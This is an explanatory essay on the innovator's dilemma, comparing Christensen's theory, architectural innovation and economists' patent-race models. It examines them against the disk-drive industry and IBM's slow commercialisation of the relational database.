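# Do established firms or startups produce the major breakthroughs? The innovator's dilemma and artificial intelligence

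## What is the innovator's dilemma, and what counts as leading a breakthrough?

The innovator's dilemma is that a well-run company can lose its market by listening to its best customers and investing in what they ask for, as good managers should. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, named the problem in a 1997 book. It is part of an older question in economics and business research about whether established firms or startups produce the major breakthroughs. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in that question because some of the world's richest companies now compete in the field against laboratories only a few years old.

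An established firm, often called an incumbent in the literature, already earns substantial profits from an older product when a new technology appears. A startup, or entrant, is a young firm with no older product to protect. Both labels depend on the date. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was a startup compared with Google in 2022 but is an established firm compared with a laboratory founded in 2025. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) similarly reclassified firms at each change of technology, so a company that was an entrant at one change was an established firm at the next.

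"Leading" a breakthrough is ambiguous too, because a firm can invent the technology, make the first successful product from it, or end up with the largest share of the market. Xerox researchers built the first personal computer with windows and a mouse in 1973, Apple made the first commercially successful one, the Macintosh, in 1984, and Microsoft led the market with Windows in the 1990s. Whether a big company or a young one led this breakthrough therefore depends on the stage. Most of the theories below concern only one or two of these stages, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between them.

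### Christensen's argument

Christensen studied the disk drive industry most closely. Its leading companies kept losing their position even though they spent heavily on research and mastered very difficult technologies. He had expected to find that they could not keep up with the pace of change, but he abandoned that idea. His new explanation has four steps and does not depend on managers being lazy or stupid.

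Customers and profit margins influence how firms invest. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, traced how customers' demands shape the way a firm divides its research money. Much of this happens below the chief executive, as middle managers decide which proposals to push upwards. They prefer a project with a large market and known buyers to one whose buyers nobody can yet name. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) report in *Disruptive Innovation*, a review of the theory's history, that this preference persisted even where senior managers had explicitly asked for new markets.

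Profit margins can also lead established firms to give up the low end of their market. *Foundations for Growth*, a 2002 article in MIT Sloan Management Review by Christensen and two co-authors, gives the example of American department stores. A full-service store made a gross margin of 40% and sold its whole stock three times a year, for a yearly return of 120% on the money it had tied up in stock. Discount chains such as Wal-Mart and Kmart made only about 23%, but they turned their stock over more than five times a year, so they also earned close to 120%. They started with paint, hardware, toys and kitchen tools, which need no salesman. A department store that matched their prices would have earned 23% three times a year, or about 70%. If it gave the same floor space to cosmetics and fashion, at margins above 50%, it could earn 150%. So the department stores left hardware to the discounters,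 which was the right decision on the figures, and faced the same choice when the discounters moved on to cheap clothing.

Products improve faster than their buyers' needs grow. A firm that keeps adding performance for its most demanding customers will eventually give its ordinary customers more than they can use, which creates an opening for a cheaper, plainer product. *Foundations for Growth* tests whether a group of customers has reached that point by asking whether they still pay extra for a better version. In the late 1990s, investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into online exchanges for steel and other commodities, hoping to displace the traditional distributors. But steel buyers regularly pay a premium for reliable supply. They did not yet have more reliability than they wanted, so there was no opening for a cheaper, plainer service.

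The new product starts in a small market. It is worse on the measures that matter to the main customers, but it has some other merit, such as being small, cheap or easy to use. Its first buyers may be the least demanding customers of the existing market, as with discount shops and the small steel mills that undercut the large integrated producers. Christensen and his co-authors call this a low-end foothold. In a new-market foothold, the first buyers are people who were not customers before. Apple, for example, sold its Apple II computer as a toy for children, who had not been customers for mainframes.

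The startup then moves upmarket, because more demanding customers offer better margins, and improves its product until it is good enough for them. The established firm also wants better margins, so it gives up the low end of the market. Ron Adner and Peter Zemsky later modelled this mathematically, and Christensen and colleagues say the model supplies the cause missing from the original theory, which is that the pursuit of profit drives both kinds of firm upmarket. By the time the startup reaches the established firm's best customers, it has years of experience and low costs, and the established firm has no better customers left to move to.

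### Sustaining, disruptive and radical

Christensen's two main terms have narrower meanings than they do in everyday business talk. A sustaining innovation improves a product in ways that a firm's best customers already value. A disruptive innovation starts out worse by those standards, wins overlooked or new customers, and improves until it takes the main market. Christensen and colleagues counted 66,773 general-interest articles between 1993 and 2016 that used the vocabulary of disruption, compared with 133 in management journals. They complained that popular writers apply it to almost any startup or threat.

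Whether an innovation is sustaining or disruptive does not depend on how difficult or novel the technology is. Christensen found that sustaining changes in disk drives ranged "from incremental to radical", and that established firms led in all of them, including some that took eight years or more of research. The disruptive changes were mostly easy and used parts that anyone could buy. A startup that offers a dramatically better product to an established firm's best customers is attempting a sustaining innovation. On Christensen's theory it will usually lose, because the established firm has more money and a strong reason to defend those customers.

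Whether an innovation is sustaining or disruptive also depends on the firm. The internet was sustaining for a mail-order retailer, since it improved what the company already did, but disruptive for a chain of shops. The MIT Sloan Management Review article describes startups that overlooked this. Online drugstores such as PlanetRx.com probably were disruptive to ordinary pharmacy chains, but the internet was a sustaining innovation for Merck-Medco, a very large company that already sold medicines by post. Merck-Medco had far more to spend and drove the startups out.

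This makes the theory more exact but harder to test, because an analyst must decide what counts as "worse", and to whom, before knowing who won. Michael Raynor, a collaborator of Christensen's, tried to address this by studying 48 ventures that the chip maker Intel had launched internally. Working from the business plans and without knowing the outcomes, the researchers predicted that ventures would survive if they offered sustaining products in markets where Intel was already established, or disruptive products from an autonomous unit. The predictions did significantly better than chance. Christensen and colleagues concede that the sample was small and that survival is a coarse measure. The study also covered only ventures inside one rich company, so it did not directly test whether startups topple leaders.

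### The separate unit

If the problem is how a firm chooses among projects, spending more on research will not solve it. Christensen recommends a separate unit with its own customers and costs, which can welcome small orders and get by on thin margins. An article he co-wrote presents Teradyne, which makes equipment for testing computer chips, as a model. In the mid-1990s its chief executive, Alexander d'Arbeloff, expected rivals to build a simple tester from inexpensive chips and off-the-shelf software. He set up a separate unit to build one first, at a quarter of the price of Teradyne's multimillion-dollar machines, kept it on a tight budget, and told it to find buyers who would welcome a limited product. Within 18 months of the tester's release in 1998, sales were running at $150 million a year.

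Clark Gilbert's study of newspapers facing the internet also suggests that a separate unit helps. Newspapers whose executives saw digital media as a threat did fund it, so lack of money was not their problem, but most of them still carried their old habits into the new business. The one that kept its market lead had set up a structurally separate venture from the start. The study covers selected cases, and a firm able to set up such a venture may be unusually well run in other ways. *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, by Danneels, treats the merits of a spin-off as one of the open issues in the theory. A separate unit also gives up some of a large firm's strengths, such as its sales force, brand and existing customers.

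### Henderson and Clark: knowing the parts but not the whole

Seven years before Christensen's book, Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, offered a different explanation for the same kind of failure, in which customers play little part. They divide a firm's product knowledge into knowledge of the components and knowledge of how the components fit together, which they call architectural knowledge. An architectural innovation changes how the parts fit together but leaves the basic idea behind each part alone. In their example, a company that makes large ceiling fans knows all about blades, motors and controls. A portable fan uses the same components, but its motor sits next to the blade in a small housing, so the company's knowledge of how they affect one another is out of date.

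Henderson and Clark argue that architectural knowledge is hard to relearn because firms do not write it down. Once an industry has settled on a standard design, the knowledge becomes part of the organisation's routines, such as who meets whom every week, which information engineers have learned to ignore, and which fix they try first. When the design changes, the blade group and the motor group keep talking to each other, possibly about the wrong things. With a radical innovation, everybody can see that the old skills are obsolete. An architectural one looks familiar, so the firm loses time before it notices the problem, and then more time undoing routines it never consciously designed. A startup also has to learn the new arrangement, but it has no old routines to undo.

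Their first example is Xerox, which had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, competitors began to sell much smaller and more reliable machines that needed little new science. Xerox took almost eight years of false starts to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time.

Their other example is the portable radio. In the mid-1950s engineers at RCA, then a leading American electronics company, built a prototype radio that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. RCA saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony, a small and fairly new Japanese company, entered the American market with such a radio, kept improving it, and won that market. For many years Sony paid RCA to license the technology, yet RCA still had great difficulty matching Sony's radios.

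Christensen also uses the radio example but draws a different lesson. He and his colleagues write that RCA put transistors into its existing markets for vacuum-tube sets, whereas Sony sold to teenagers who had never owned a radio. His explanation and Henderson and Clark's seem to fit different parts of the story. RCA's early indifference looks like Christensen's mechanism, in which a sensible firm passes over a poor product that its customers have not asked for. But once Sony's success was obvious, RCA had every reason to respond and owned the patents, yet it still lagged, as Henderson and Clark would expect.

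Their systematic evidence comes from the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon chips. They interviewed over a hundred people and assembled data on every development project in that industry from 1962 to 1986. The core technology barely changed, yet the industry went through four waves of architectural innovation, and a new entrant took the lead in each. They studied only this industry, and chose it partly because it offered several such episodes. By contrast, the leading disk-drive firms Christensen studied coped well with new architectures whenever their existing customers wanted them.

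### The economists' incentives

Economists had reached the problem earlier, through the simpler question of how much each firm stands to gain. Suppose an old product earns its maker 100 a year, and a new product would wholly replace it and earn 120. An established firm with no rival in sight gains only 20 by developing the new product, because it loses the 100 it already had. A startup has no old sales to lose, so it gains the full 120. The loss of a firm's old sales to its own new product is called cannibalisation. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and it holds even if the established firm has no bad habits or short-sighted customers.

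This depends on the established firm feeling safe from competition. If a startup is certain to develop the product when the established firm doesn't, the established firm is choosing between 120 and nothing, so it has the same 120 at stake as the startup.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the threat can do more than even things up. Let the old product survive the startup's arrival, so that the two firms share the market: the established firm then earns 40 and the startup 50. If the established firm gets the new product first, it has the whole market to itself and earns 120. Keeping the startup out is worth 120 − 40 = 80 to the established firm, and getting in is worth only 50 to the startup. In an auction for the patent the established firm would win. The general condition is that

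profit of a single firm with both products > established firm's profit after entry + startup's profit after entry,

here 120 > 40 + 50, which usually holds because competing firms push each other's prices down. Innovating early in order to keep a rival out is called pre-emption, and it has some odd consequences. The established firm would pay up to 60 for the patent merely to lock it in a drawer, since it would then go on earning 100 where it would otherwise earn 40. It can also afford to be bad at research. As Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, puts their thesis, the patent system gives an inefficient monopolist reason to outspend more efficient rivals.

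In that auction, however, everyone knows when the new product will arrive and what it costs to get there first. In real research, the arrival date is uncertain. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if spending buys only a better chance of an early discovery, the established firm spends less than the startup and, more often than not, loses the race. Each extra dollar it spends hastens the end of its old profits, while the startup has no old profits to lose. The result holds when the new product wholly or very largely replaces the old one.

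Invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the new product earns 120 and wipes out the old one, which earns 100. Suppose also that, with distant years discounted, a third of the future lies before anyone makes the discovery, a third after the established firm makes it, and a third after the startup does. The established firm can then expect 100 in the first case, 120 in the second and nothing in the third, an average of 73. The startup can expect 120 in one case out of three, an average of 40. A discovery today would guarantee either firm 120, so it is worth 47 to the established firm and 80 to the startup.

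With the milder product, which leaves room for two firms, the same calculation gives the established firm an average of (100 + 120 + 40) / 3, or 87, and the startup an average of 50 / 3, or 17. A discovery today is worth 33 to each, so uncertainty has eliminated the established firm's advantage.

| Yearly gain from having the new product first | Established firm | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces the old product, no rival in sight | 20 | 120 |
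| It replaces the old product, a rival will otherwise get it | 120 | 120 |
| The old product survives, a rival will otherwise get the new one | 80 | 50 |
| It replaces the old product, date uncertain | 47 | 80 |
| The old product survives, date uncertain | 33 | 33 |

The gains in the bottom row depend on when the discovery is expected. If it is far off, so that half of the future that counts comes before it, the gains are 30 for the established firm and about 38 for the startup. If it is near, and only a fifth comes before it, they are 36 and 30. An established firm has good reason to delay while a breakthrough looks remote and to hurry once it looks close, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from complacency followed by panic.

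Reinganum's result depends heavily on the assumption that past research gives a firm no head start. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, contrasts models of this type, in which no firm can pull ahead and pre-emption is impossible, with models without uncertainty, in which an arbitrarily small lead is enough to shut a rival out. Which type is more realistic depends on the technology, and especially on whether knowledge builds up inside a firm or spreads to everyone.

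### Which firms should fail, and when

The economists' models mainly concern invention, when firms decide to spend on research and race for a patent. Christensen, and Henderson and Clark, assume that established firms can invent perfectly well and often have, and they look for the trouble later, in the product and the market. Both accounts are therefore consistent with cases in which a large company invents something and a startup profits from it. Such cases are harder to reconcile with the reasoning of Arrow and Reinganum, which implies that the large company should have put less into the research to begin with.

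If Christensen is right, firms with demanding, profitable customers are in danger from products those customers do not want yet. Such a firm will usually know about the new product and may have built one. It fails later, when the cheap version has become good enough and the firm has to catch up. A separate unit should protect it from this danger, and it should be safe against a startup that offers its best customers something better. Christensen doubts that fear of cannibalisation is the root cause, because a product that opens a new market takes no sales from the old one at first. But if the firm waits until the new product enters its home market, the fear becomes "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

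Henderson and Clark argue that an established firm can fail even when its customers want the new product and it invests heavily in making it. The danger comes from products that rearrange familiar parts, and it is greatest for a firm with long experience of one stable design. A firm with this problem tries hard but keeps making the wrong product, as Xerox did for almost eight years.

By Arrow's reasoning, a firm innovates most slowly when it has the largest profits to replace and no rival in view, and it should speed up as soon as a credible rival appears. Gilbert and Newbery would expect the firm to innovate first if it sees the rival coming in time and can estimate roughly when it will arrive. Reinganum would still expect the startup to win if the new product will completely replace the old one and nobody knows how long the research will take. In all three cases the firm's behaviour should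 follow its profits, so a company that holds back a finished product while its old business is growing, then releases it within months of a rival's launch, is acting on its financial incentives. Christensen would expect the same company to still be explaining, at that point, why its customers don't need the product.

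## Does the disk-drive evidence support the theory?

Christensen based his theory on the makers of hard disk drives, and economists and historians have argued about that industry ever since. A disk drive stores a computer's data as magnetic marks on spinning platters. Most independent drive makers sold to computer manufacturers, which built the drives into their machines. A drive maker's best customers could therefore tell it exactly how many megabytes they wanted in next year's model.

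Christensen's *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, a 1993 article in Business History Review, takes its figures from the Disk/Trend Report, an annual survey of the trade. Few data exist for the years before the survey, so most of his statistics start in 1976. He also interviewed executives and 13 early members of IBM's disk drive team. According to his 1997 book, the industry consisted of 17 firms in 1976, mostly large and diversified. By 1995 all except IBM's disk drive business had failed or sold out to another company.

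### Five sizes of drive

The industry named each generation of drives after the diameter of its disks, and each smaller size first sold for use in a new, smaller kind of computer. Mainframes, the large central computers of corporations and governments, used 14-inch disks. Minicomputers, which a single department or laboratory could afford, used 8-inch disks, and the later sizes went into desktop and then portable machines. The table follows Christensen's account.

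| Disk size | First main buyers | Early leaders | What happened to the leaders in the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 inches | Makers of mainframes | IBM (for its own computers), Control Data, Memorex | – |
| 8 inches, from 1978 | Makers of minicomputers | Shugart Associates, Micropolis, Priam, Quantum | Two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never launched an 8-inch drive; the rest were about two years late |
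| 5.25 inches, from 1980 | Makers of desktop computers | Seagate, MiniScribe | Of the four 8-inch leaders, only Micropolis became a significant 5.25-inch maker |
| 3.5 inches, from 1984 | Makers of portable computers | Rodime, then Conner Peripherals and Quantum | Seagate had a prototype in 1985 but shipped nothing until 1988 |
| 2.5 inches, from 1989 | Makers of notebook computers | PrairieTek, then Conner Peripherals | Conner, a leader in 3.5-inch drives, took most of the new market within about a year |

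The change from 8-inch to 5.25-inch drives shows why sensible managers hesitated. In 1981, by the figures in Christensen's book, a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes and cost $3,000, or $50 a megabyte. A 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and cost $2,000, or $200 a megabyte. It also took about five times as long to find a piece of data. Minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes, and to reach 60 they would have needed six of the new drives, for $12,000.

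A company designing a desktop computer judged the same two drives differently. The small drive weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and took up about a quarter of the space. Few desktop users had any use for 60 megabytes in 1981, so the small drive's lower price, $2,000 instead of $3,000, mattered more than the large drive's extra capacity.

Over the following decade, the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50% a year, while the capacity that came with a typical minicomputer grew by about 25%. At these rates, small drives starting at 10 megabytes would take about ten years to catch up with a requirement that started at 60 megabytes, although they would reach 60 megabytes in about four and a half. Makers of the smallest minicomputers needed less and could switch much earlier. An 8-inch maker that looked only at its main customers therefore had several years in which the small drive was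 the wrong product for them.

"Capacity wanted" is a rougher measure than these growth rates suggest. Christensen fitted a line through the yearly capacity that manufacturers shipped with the median-priced computer in each class. This measures what buyers got at the prices of the time. If they would have used more storage had it been cheaper, the line understates how much they wanted, and drive capacity was not outgrowing customers' needs as quickly as the charts imply.

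### New parts and new sizes

Leading firms handled new components well. Early drives used much of each disk for markers showing where a new piece of data started, so engineers devised codes that wasted less space. Better codes and recording heads fit more megabytes on a disk, which existing customers wanted. Of the 116 new technologies that Christensen later counted in the industry's history, 111 were sustaining innovations like these, and established firms led in all 111. They struggled with the few that offered less capacity in a smaller drive.

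Smaller drives also required a new arrangement of parts. An 8-inch drive usually had a mains-voltage motor in the corner that turned the disks through pulleys and a belt, while a 5.25-inch drive had a flat low-voltage motor directly under the spindle. Christensen recognised this as an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense, so their theory suggested that the established firms' engineers might have been stuck in an old way of designing drives.

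Christensen tested Henderson and Clark's explanation in his doctoral thesis by asking whether established firms or entrants got more performance out of the same set of components. Individual firms differed consistently, but he found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. That counts against the explanation in this industry, though not decisively, because the comparison included only firms that brought out a drive and so missed any whose engineers failed to design one.

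Seagate's experience fits Christensen's own explanation better. Seagate had led the 5.25-inch generation, and by early 1985 its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes. The marketing staff showed them to existing customers, such as IBM's desktop computer business, which wanted 40 to 60 megabytes for its next machines. The prototype held 20 and cost more per megabyte. Seagate forecast sales of the small drive below $50 million a year, but it needed a successor to a product that brought in $300 million. It shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, which former Seagate and MiniScribe employees had started with money from the computer maker Compaq, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987. When Seagate followed in 1988, it sold its small drives almost entirely to makers of desktop computers.

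The change to 2.5 inches is a useful control, because the drive shrank again but the leader kept its place. A startup, PrairieTek, was first to market in 1989. Conner announced its own version in early 1990 and had 95% of sales by the end of that year. Conner's existing customers made laptops and were moving to notebooks, so they wanted the smaller drive at once. Christensen would predict this outcome, but it is a single episode, and Conner was only a few years old, with little time to acquire the habits that Henderson and Clark worry about.

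The disk-drive evidence mostly compares newcomers to a product with firms already making the previous version, and not all of the newcomers were young or small. Xerox bought Shugart Associates in 1977, when Shugart made only floppy disk drives, and then steered it into hard drives, so one of the "entrants" that led the 8-inch generation was a subsidiary of a very large company. Shugart was never profitable, and Xerox closed it in 1985. Its failure may owe as much to Xerox as to the 5.25-inch drive. Several other drive makers faded quickly after larger companies bought them. In Japan, every independent maker came from a related business, and none was a startup.

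### How much of the delay was about money?

Christensen doubted that fear of cannibalisation was the root cause of the leaders' delay. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measures the effect of that fear, using data from the Disk/Trend Reports on 178 firms worldwide over 23 years. Across all four changes in drive size, only about half of the established firms ever brought out the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. This supports Christensen's account of who moved first, although he relied on the same trade reports.

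Igami then built a mathematical model of the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers, covering 1981 to 1998. By "innovation" he means bringing the new drive to market. The whole industry knew which sizes were coming, so the study is about the first successful product, not invention. The model includes cannibalisation, pre-emption and any difference in launch costs between established firms and entrants.

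Igami estimated the model in three steps, which his 2013 working paper describes in detail. He began with demand, using prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two drive sizes. The more readily they switched, the more a firm's own 3.5-inch drive would reduce its 5.25-inch sales.

Next he inferred production costs, which firms keep secret, from prices and quantities, assuming that each firm chose the output that earned it the most given what its rivals were producing. He could then calculate a firm's yearly profit for any number of rivals making either size, including how much it would lose when one more firm launched the new drive. That loss gives a firm a motive for pre-emption.

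In the last step, Igami used the timing of firms' decisions to estimate the one remaining unknown, the one-off cost of launching the new drive. In each year of the model, an established firm can keep making the old drive, launch the new one or leave the industry, and an outsider can enter or stay out. All of them look ahead and take account of what the others will do. Igami chose the launch costs that made the firms' actual decisions most likely, separately for established firms and entrants.

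Igami inferred the costs of launching from firms' behaviour rather than from their accounts. In an invented example, a launch would add 30 to an established firm's future profits and 80 to an entrant's. If half the established firms launch while most potential entrants stay out, launching must be much cheaper for the established firms. Igami's estimates gave established firms a substantial cost advantage, but because he inferred it this way, it depends on the model being right about everything else, including who counts as a potential entrant.

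Igami used the model to simulate the industry's history with each force removed in turn. When established firms ignored the damage to their old sales, much of their lag disappeared. This damage, known as cannibalisation, explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and entrants. The 2013 working paper put its share of the timing gap at 51% or more. Pre-emption and lower launch costs both pushed established firms to move sooner, so neither can account for the delay. Igami suggests that much of what researchers had attributed to sluggish organisations may have been a financial calculation.

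The result favours Arrow's reasoning over Gilbert and Newbery's in this industry. Incumbents had a strong motive to pre-empt rivals, but the motive Arrow described outweighed it, probably because a drive maker that launched early still faced dozens of rivals rather than the single one in Gilbert and Newbery's auction.

Igami also used the model to test government policies. A ban on imported drives would have discouraged innovation and hurt consumers. Broad patents would sometimes have made society better off, by saving the money firms spent duplicating one another's launches rather than by encouraging innovation. An earlier version of the paper, Igami (2011), also tested subsidies for established firms' research and a ban on contracts that stop employees from joining or starting a rival. He concluded that the overall effect of such policies was fairly limited.

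None of this quite refutes Christensen. Igami studied a setting in which the two sizes of drive compete for the same desktop computers, but Christensen's argument begins earlier, when Seagate was turning down a drive that only laptop makers wanted. Igami's model also assumes that firms correctly anticipate how their market will develop, whereas the managers Christensen studied made their worst mistakes in forecasting markets that did not yet exist. The two accounts can describe successive stages of the same delay: a firm first ignores the small drive because its customers do not want it, and once they do, it holds back because the new drive would take sales from its larger ones.

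### What became of the winners

The most prominent attack came from the Harvard historian Jill Lepore in "The Disruption Machine", a New Yorker essay of June 2014 in which she re-examined Christensen's cases. According to Slate (2014), she objected that Seagate, which Christensen had presented as a typical victim of disruption, was still a leader in disk drives, while many of the firms that had challenged the leaders had failed. She also thought labour problems had harmed U.S. Steel more than small mills had, and the company was still the largest domestic producer. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* quotes her as saying that most of the entrants he celebrated "no longer exist".

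Christensen replied angrily in an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek. Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen* reports that he agreed with Lepore that people overuse the word "disruption", but called her attack "a criminal act of dishonesty". *Of waves and ripples*, a defence published by Deloitte, the consulting firm where his collaborator Raynor worked, presented her as the latest in a line of critics who wanted to discredit the theory instead of correcting its flaws. Slate argued that Lepore had picked her counterexamples as selectively as Christensen had picked his examples, so neither set settled the matter.

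As Electronic Design noted, Christensen did not discuss the disk drives in that interview. But he had discussed Seagate twenty years earlier, in a footnote to the 1993 article. Seagate's revenue had stalled by 1988 as 3.5-inch drives took its desktop sales. In 1989 it bought Control Data's disk drive business and used that company's advanced components to build a strong position in drives for engineering workstations. Christensen agreed with most observers that the purchase had saved the company. In personal computers, its original market, Seagate had fallen to a weak third place by 1993, behind Conner and Quantum.

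Lepore and Christensen were therefore both right about Seagate, at different dates. By 1993 the newcomers Conner and Quantum had overtaken it in its home market. But Seagate bought Conner in 1996, and in 2006 it bought Maxtor, which had acquired Quantum's drive business in 2001.

Lepore also objected to Christensen's measure of success, whose results depend heavily on the period chosen. His original research counted a firm as successful if its revenue passed $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any single year from 1977 to 1989, even if it later left the market. Rodime, which pioneered the 3.5-inch drive and reached revenues of more than $100 million, would count as a success even though it withdrew in 1991. The measure is reasonable for judging who first made a successful product of a new size, but it cannot show who led the market in the long run.

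Quantum is similarly hard to classify. It was a successful 8-inch maker that almost entirely missed the 5.25-inch generation. As its revenue dried up in 1986 and 1987, it merged with Plus Development, a 3.5-inch business that it partly owned, and Plus's executives took over the combined company. Christensen, like most industry observers, treats the result as essentially a new firm. One could equally say that an established firm survived by backing a separate unit, which is what he recommends. The choice determines whether one of the industry's main companies counts as a successful new firm or a surviving established one.

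Christensen's own totals also weaken any claim that newcomers were the safer bet, because most firms of both kinds failed and established firms had only a slightly worse chance of survival. He counts 129 firms that entered the industry between 1976 and 1995, of which 109 failed. About 16% of the entrants survived, compared with one of the 17 original firms, or 6%. At the entrants' rate, two or three of the original firms would have survived instead of one. The true difference may be smaller, because many entrants had fewer years in which to fail.

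The charge that Christensen picked his cases is partly fair. He focused on four smaller drive sizes that won large parts of the market, and a history of successful new designs will make new designs look dangerous to established firms. His statistical analysis did include others, such as a removable-cartridge drive from Syquest that stayed in a small niche, but his narrative centered on the successful ones. He also left out drive makers owned by computer manufacturers, since IBM, for example, adopted a new size whenever its own personal computers needed it. That exclusion makes sense for his question, but it removes IBM, the industry's most durable established firm, from the comparison of who launched when.

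Lepore's remaining complaint was that the theory cannot be used to predict outcomes. A fund that Christensen started on its principles soon collapsed, and in 2007 he expected the iPhone to fail. After it succeeded, he explained that he had seen it as a sustaining innovation competing with Nokia's phones, when it was a disruptive one competing with the laptop. That may be correct, but it was not a prediction. Christensen could avoid this problem with disk drives because computer makers' requirements in megabytes gave him a clear measure before anyone knew the winner, which few other products have.

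The finding that established firms tended to launch the smaller sizes late or not at all holds despite these objections, and Igami's count confirms it. Their customers plausibly caused the delay in the early years of each size, and the contrast between Seagate and Conner supports that explanation. Once old and new drives were competing for the same buyers, the threat to existing sales seems to have mattered more. Christensen chose the industry because its products and firms turned over so quickly, and his book compares it to the fruit flies that geneticists study. That makes it useful for studying how leaders fall behind, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

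## How did IBM invent the relational database and lose the market to Oracle?

Unlike the disk-drive makers, which were late with products their rivals had launched, IBM was late with a product it had invented itself. Edgar Codd, a mathematician at IBM, described the relational database in 1970, and IBM's researchers had given a customer a working version by 1977. IBM did not announce one for its main line of computers until 1983. By then Oracle, a startup whose founder had read the researchers' papers, had been selling its own for four years.

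Much of the first-hand evidence comes from two oral histories. *The 1995 SQL Reunion* (McJones, 1997) is a transcript of a day of conversation among the people who built IBM's early relational systems. The Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007) brought several of them together again, with former staff of Oracle and other rivals. The participants spoke long after the events, and many had worked on the projects that IBM held back, so their account of IBM's motives should be read with some caution.

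### What a database did before 1970

IBM's main database was IMS, the Information Management System. According to IBM's *Information Management Systems*, a company history, IBM developed it with Rockwell, the main contractor for the Apollo spacecraft, to track millions of parts. It started running at Rockwell in August 1968, and IBM began selling it to other businesses the same year. Banks and airlines came to rely on it for withdrawals and reservations because it handled large numbers of simple, repeated transactions quickly.

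IMS stored data as a tree. A company might put each department at the top of a branch and its employees underneath. Each record held pointers, which were the addresses of the next records. To find something, a programmer wrote a program that started at a known record and followed the pointers, so a new question needed a new program. Marilyn Bohl, who had managed work on IMS, said in the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Plenary 1* (2007) that users could ask it only "pre-planned questions". Changing the structure of the data was also slow. Don Haderle, the technical lead of IBM's later database DB2, recalled that IMS customers could do it only on Saturdays, which gave them one attempt a week.

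IMS's main rivals used a network design, which let a record belong to several branches at once, but programmers still had to follow pointers to reach the data. Codd proposed a relational model that removed this navigation. It stores data in tables and links rows by the values they contain, such as a name that appears in both. The user states what data they want, and the software works out how to find it.

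### One question asked both ways

Suppose a company keeps this table, called "employee":

| Name | Salary | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30,000 | Carl |
| Ben | 42,000 | Carl |
| Carl | 40,000 | Dora |
| Dora | 60,000 | – |

IBM's researchers liked to demonstrate their system by asking which employees earned more than their managers. In SQL, the language they designed for such requests, the question is four short lines:

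```
SELECT e.name
FROM employee e, employee m
WHERE e.manager = m.name
AND e.salary > m.salary
```

The letters e and m stand for two copies of the same table, one read as a list of employees and the other as a list of managers. The third line pairs each employee with their manager, and the fourth keeps only the pairs in which the employee earns more. The answer is Ben, who earns 2,000 more than Carl.

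With the tree of departments and employees, a programmer would have to write out a route:

1. Go to the first department and read the name of its manager.
2. Step through the employees underneath until the manager's record turns up, and store the salary.
3. Go back to the department's first employee and step through the list again, printing the name of anyone who earns more than the stored figure.
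4. Move to the next department and start again, until there are none left.

Even this works only if each manager's record sits in the department that he or she manages. Carl may be filed under head office, and then the program has to search the rest of the tree for him and return to where it was. If the company later reorganises the tree, somebody has to rewrite the program. Don Chamberlin, one of the two designers of SQL, had been IBM's local expert on the network design when he heard Codd lecture. He called it a conversion experience, and remembered Codd writing questions in a single line that would have taken Chamberlin five pages of program to answer.

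The short version was slower to run at first because the programmer no longer supplied the route to the data. With 10,000 employees, the simplest method compares every employee with every possible manager, which takes 100 million comparisons. An index, like the one in a book, reduces that to 10,000 look-ups. Sorting both copies of the table and reading them side by side may be faster still. But if the question covers only one department of 20 people, 20 look-ups are much quicker than sorting 10,000 records.

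A relational database therefore has to estimate which method will take the least work before it starts. Michael Blasgen and Kapali Eswaran of IBM compared about 15 methods in 1974 and 1975 and found that the best one depended on the question. Making the choice also takes time. In one early test, the researchers found that their software had read 92 blocks of data to avoid reading two.

Raymond Lorie, another IBM researcher, largely solved that problem for repeated transactions. His software chose the route once, turned it into machine instructions and saved them for reuse. Blasgen claimed that the system could then handle a simple bank transaction as fast as any database of the day. His claim is not independent evidence, because he managed the project and wrote the test program himself, and he admitted taking some liberties with it.

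### From Codd's paper to DB2

The table sets IBM's progress beside its rivals'.

| Year | IBM | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Codd publishes the relational model | |
| 1973 | A research group gathers in San Jose to build a relational system | Two professors at Berkeley start a rival project, Ingres |
| 1974 | Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce publish SQL, then called SEQUEL | |
| 1976 | Fourteen authors describe the IBM prototype, System R | The Berkeley group publishes the design of Ingres |
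| 1977 | Pratt & Whitney, a maker of jet engines, becomes the first customer to try System R | Larry Ellison and partners found the company later renamed Oracle |
| 1979 | The System R project winds down | Ellison's company brings out its first database |
| 1981 | IBM announces SQL/DS, for its smaller mainframes | |
| 1983 | IBM announces DB2, for its largest mainframes | Oracle rewrites its database to run on many makes of computer |

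Some published dates are wrong. IBM's *The relational database* dates Ellison's first product to 1977, but Ken Jacobs, who joined Oracle in 1981, said the company started that year and released the product in 1979. SQL/DS is sometimes dated to 1980, but Codd's article on its announcement appeared in February 1981. The date of DB2 depends on what counts as a launch. IBM sent it to six customers in November 1982, announced it on 7 June 1983 and did not make it generally available until April 1985.

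The System R project always had fewer than twenty people, and its software was about 80,000 lines long. Pratt & Whitney used the software to track parts, and the drug company Upjohn used it for clinical trial results.

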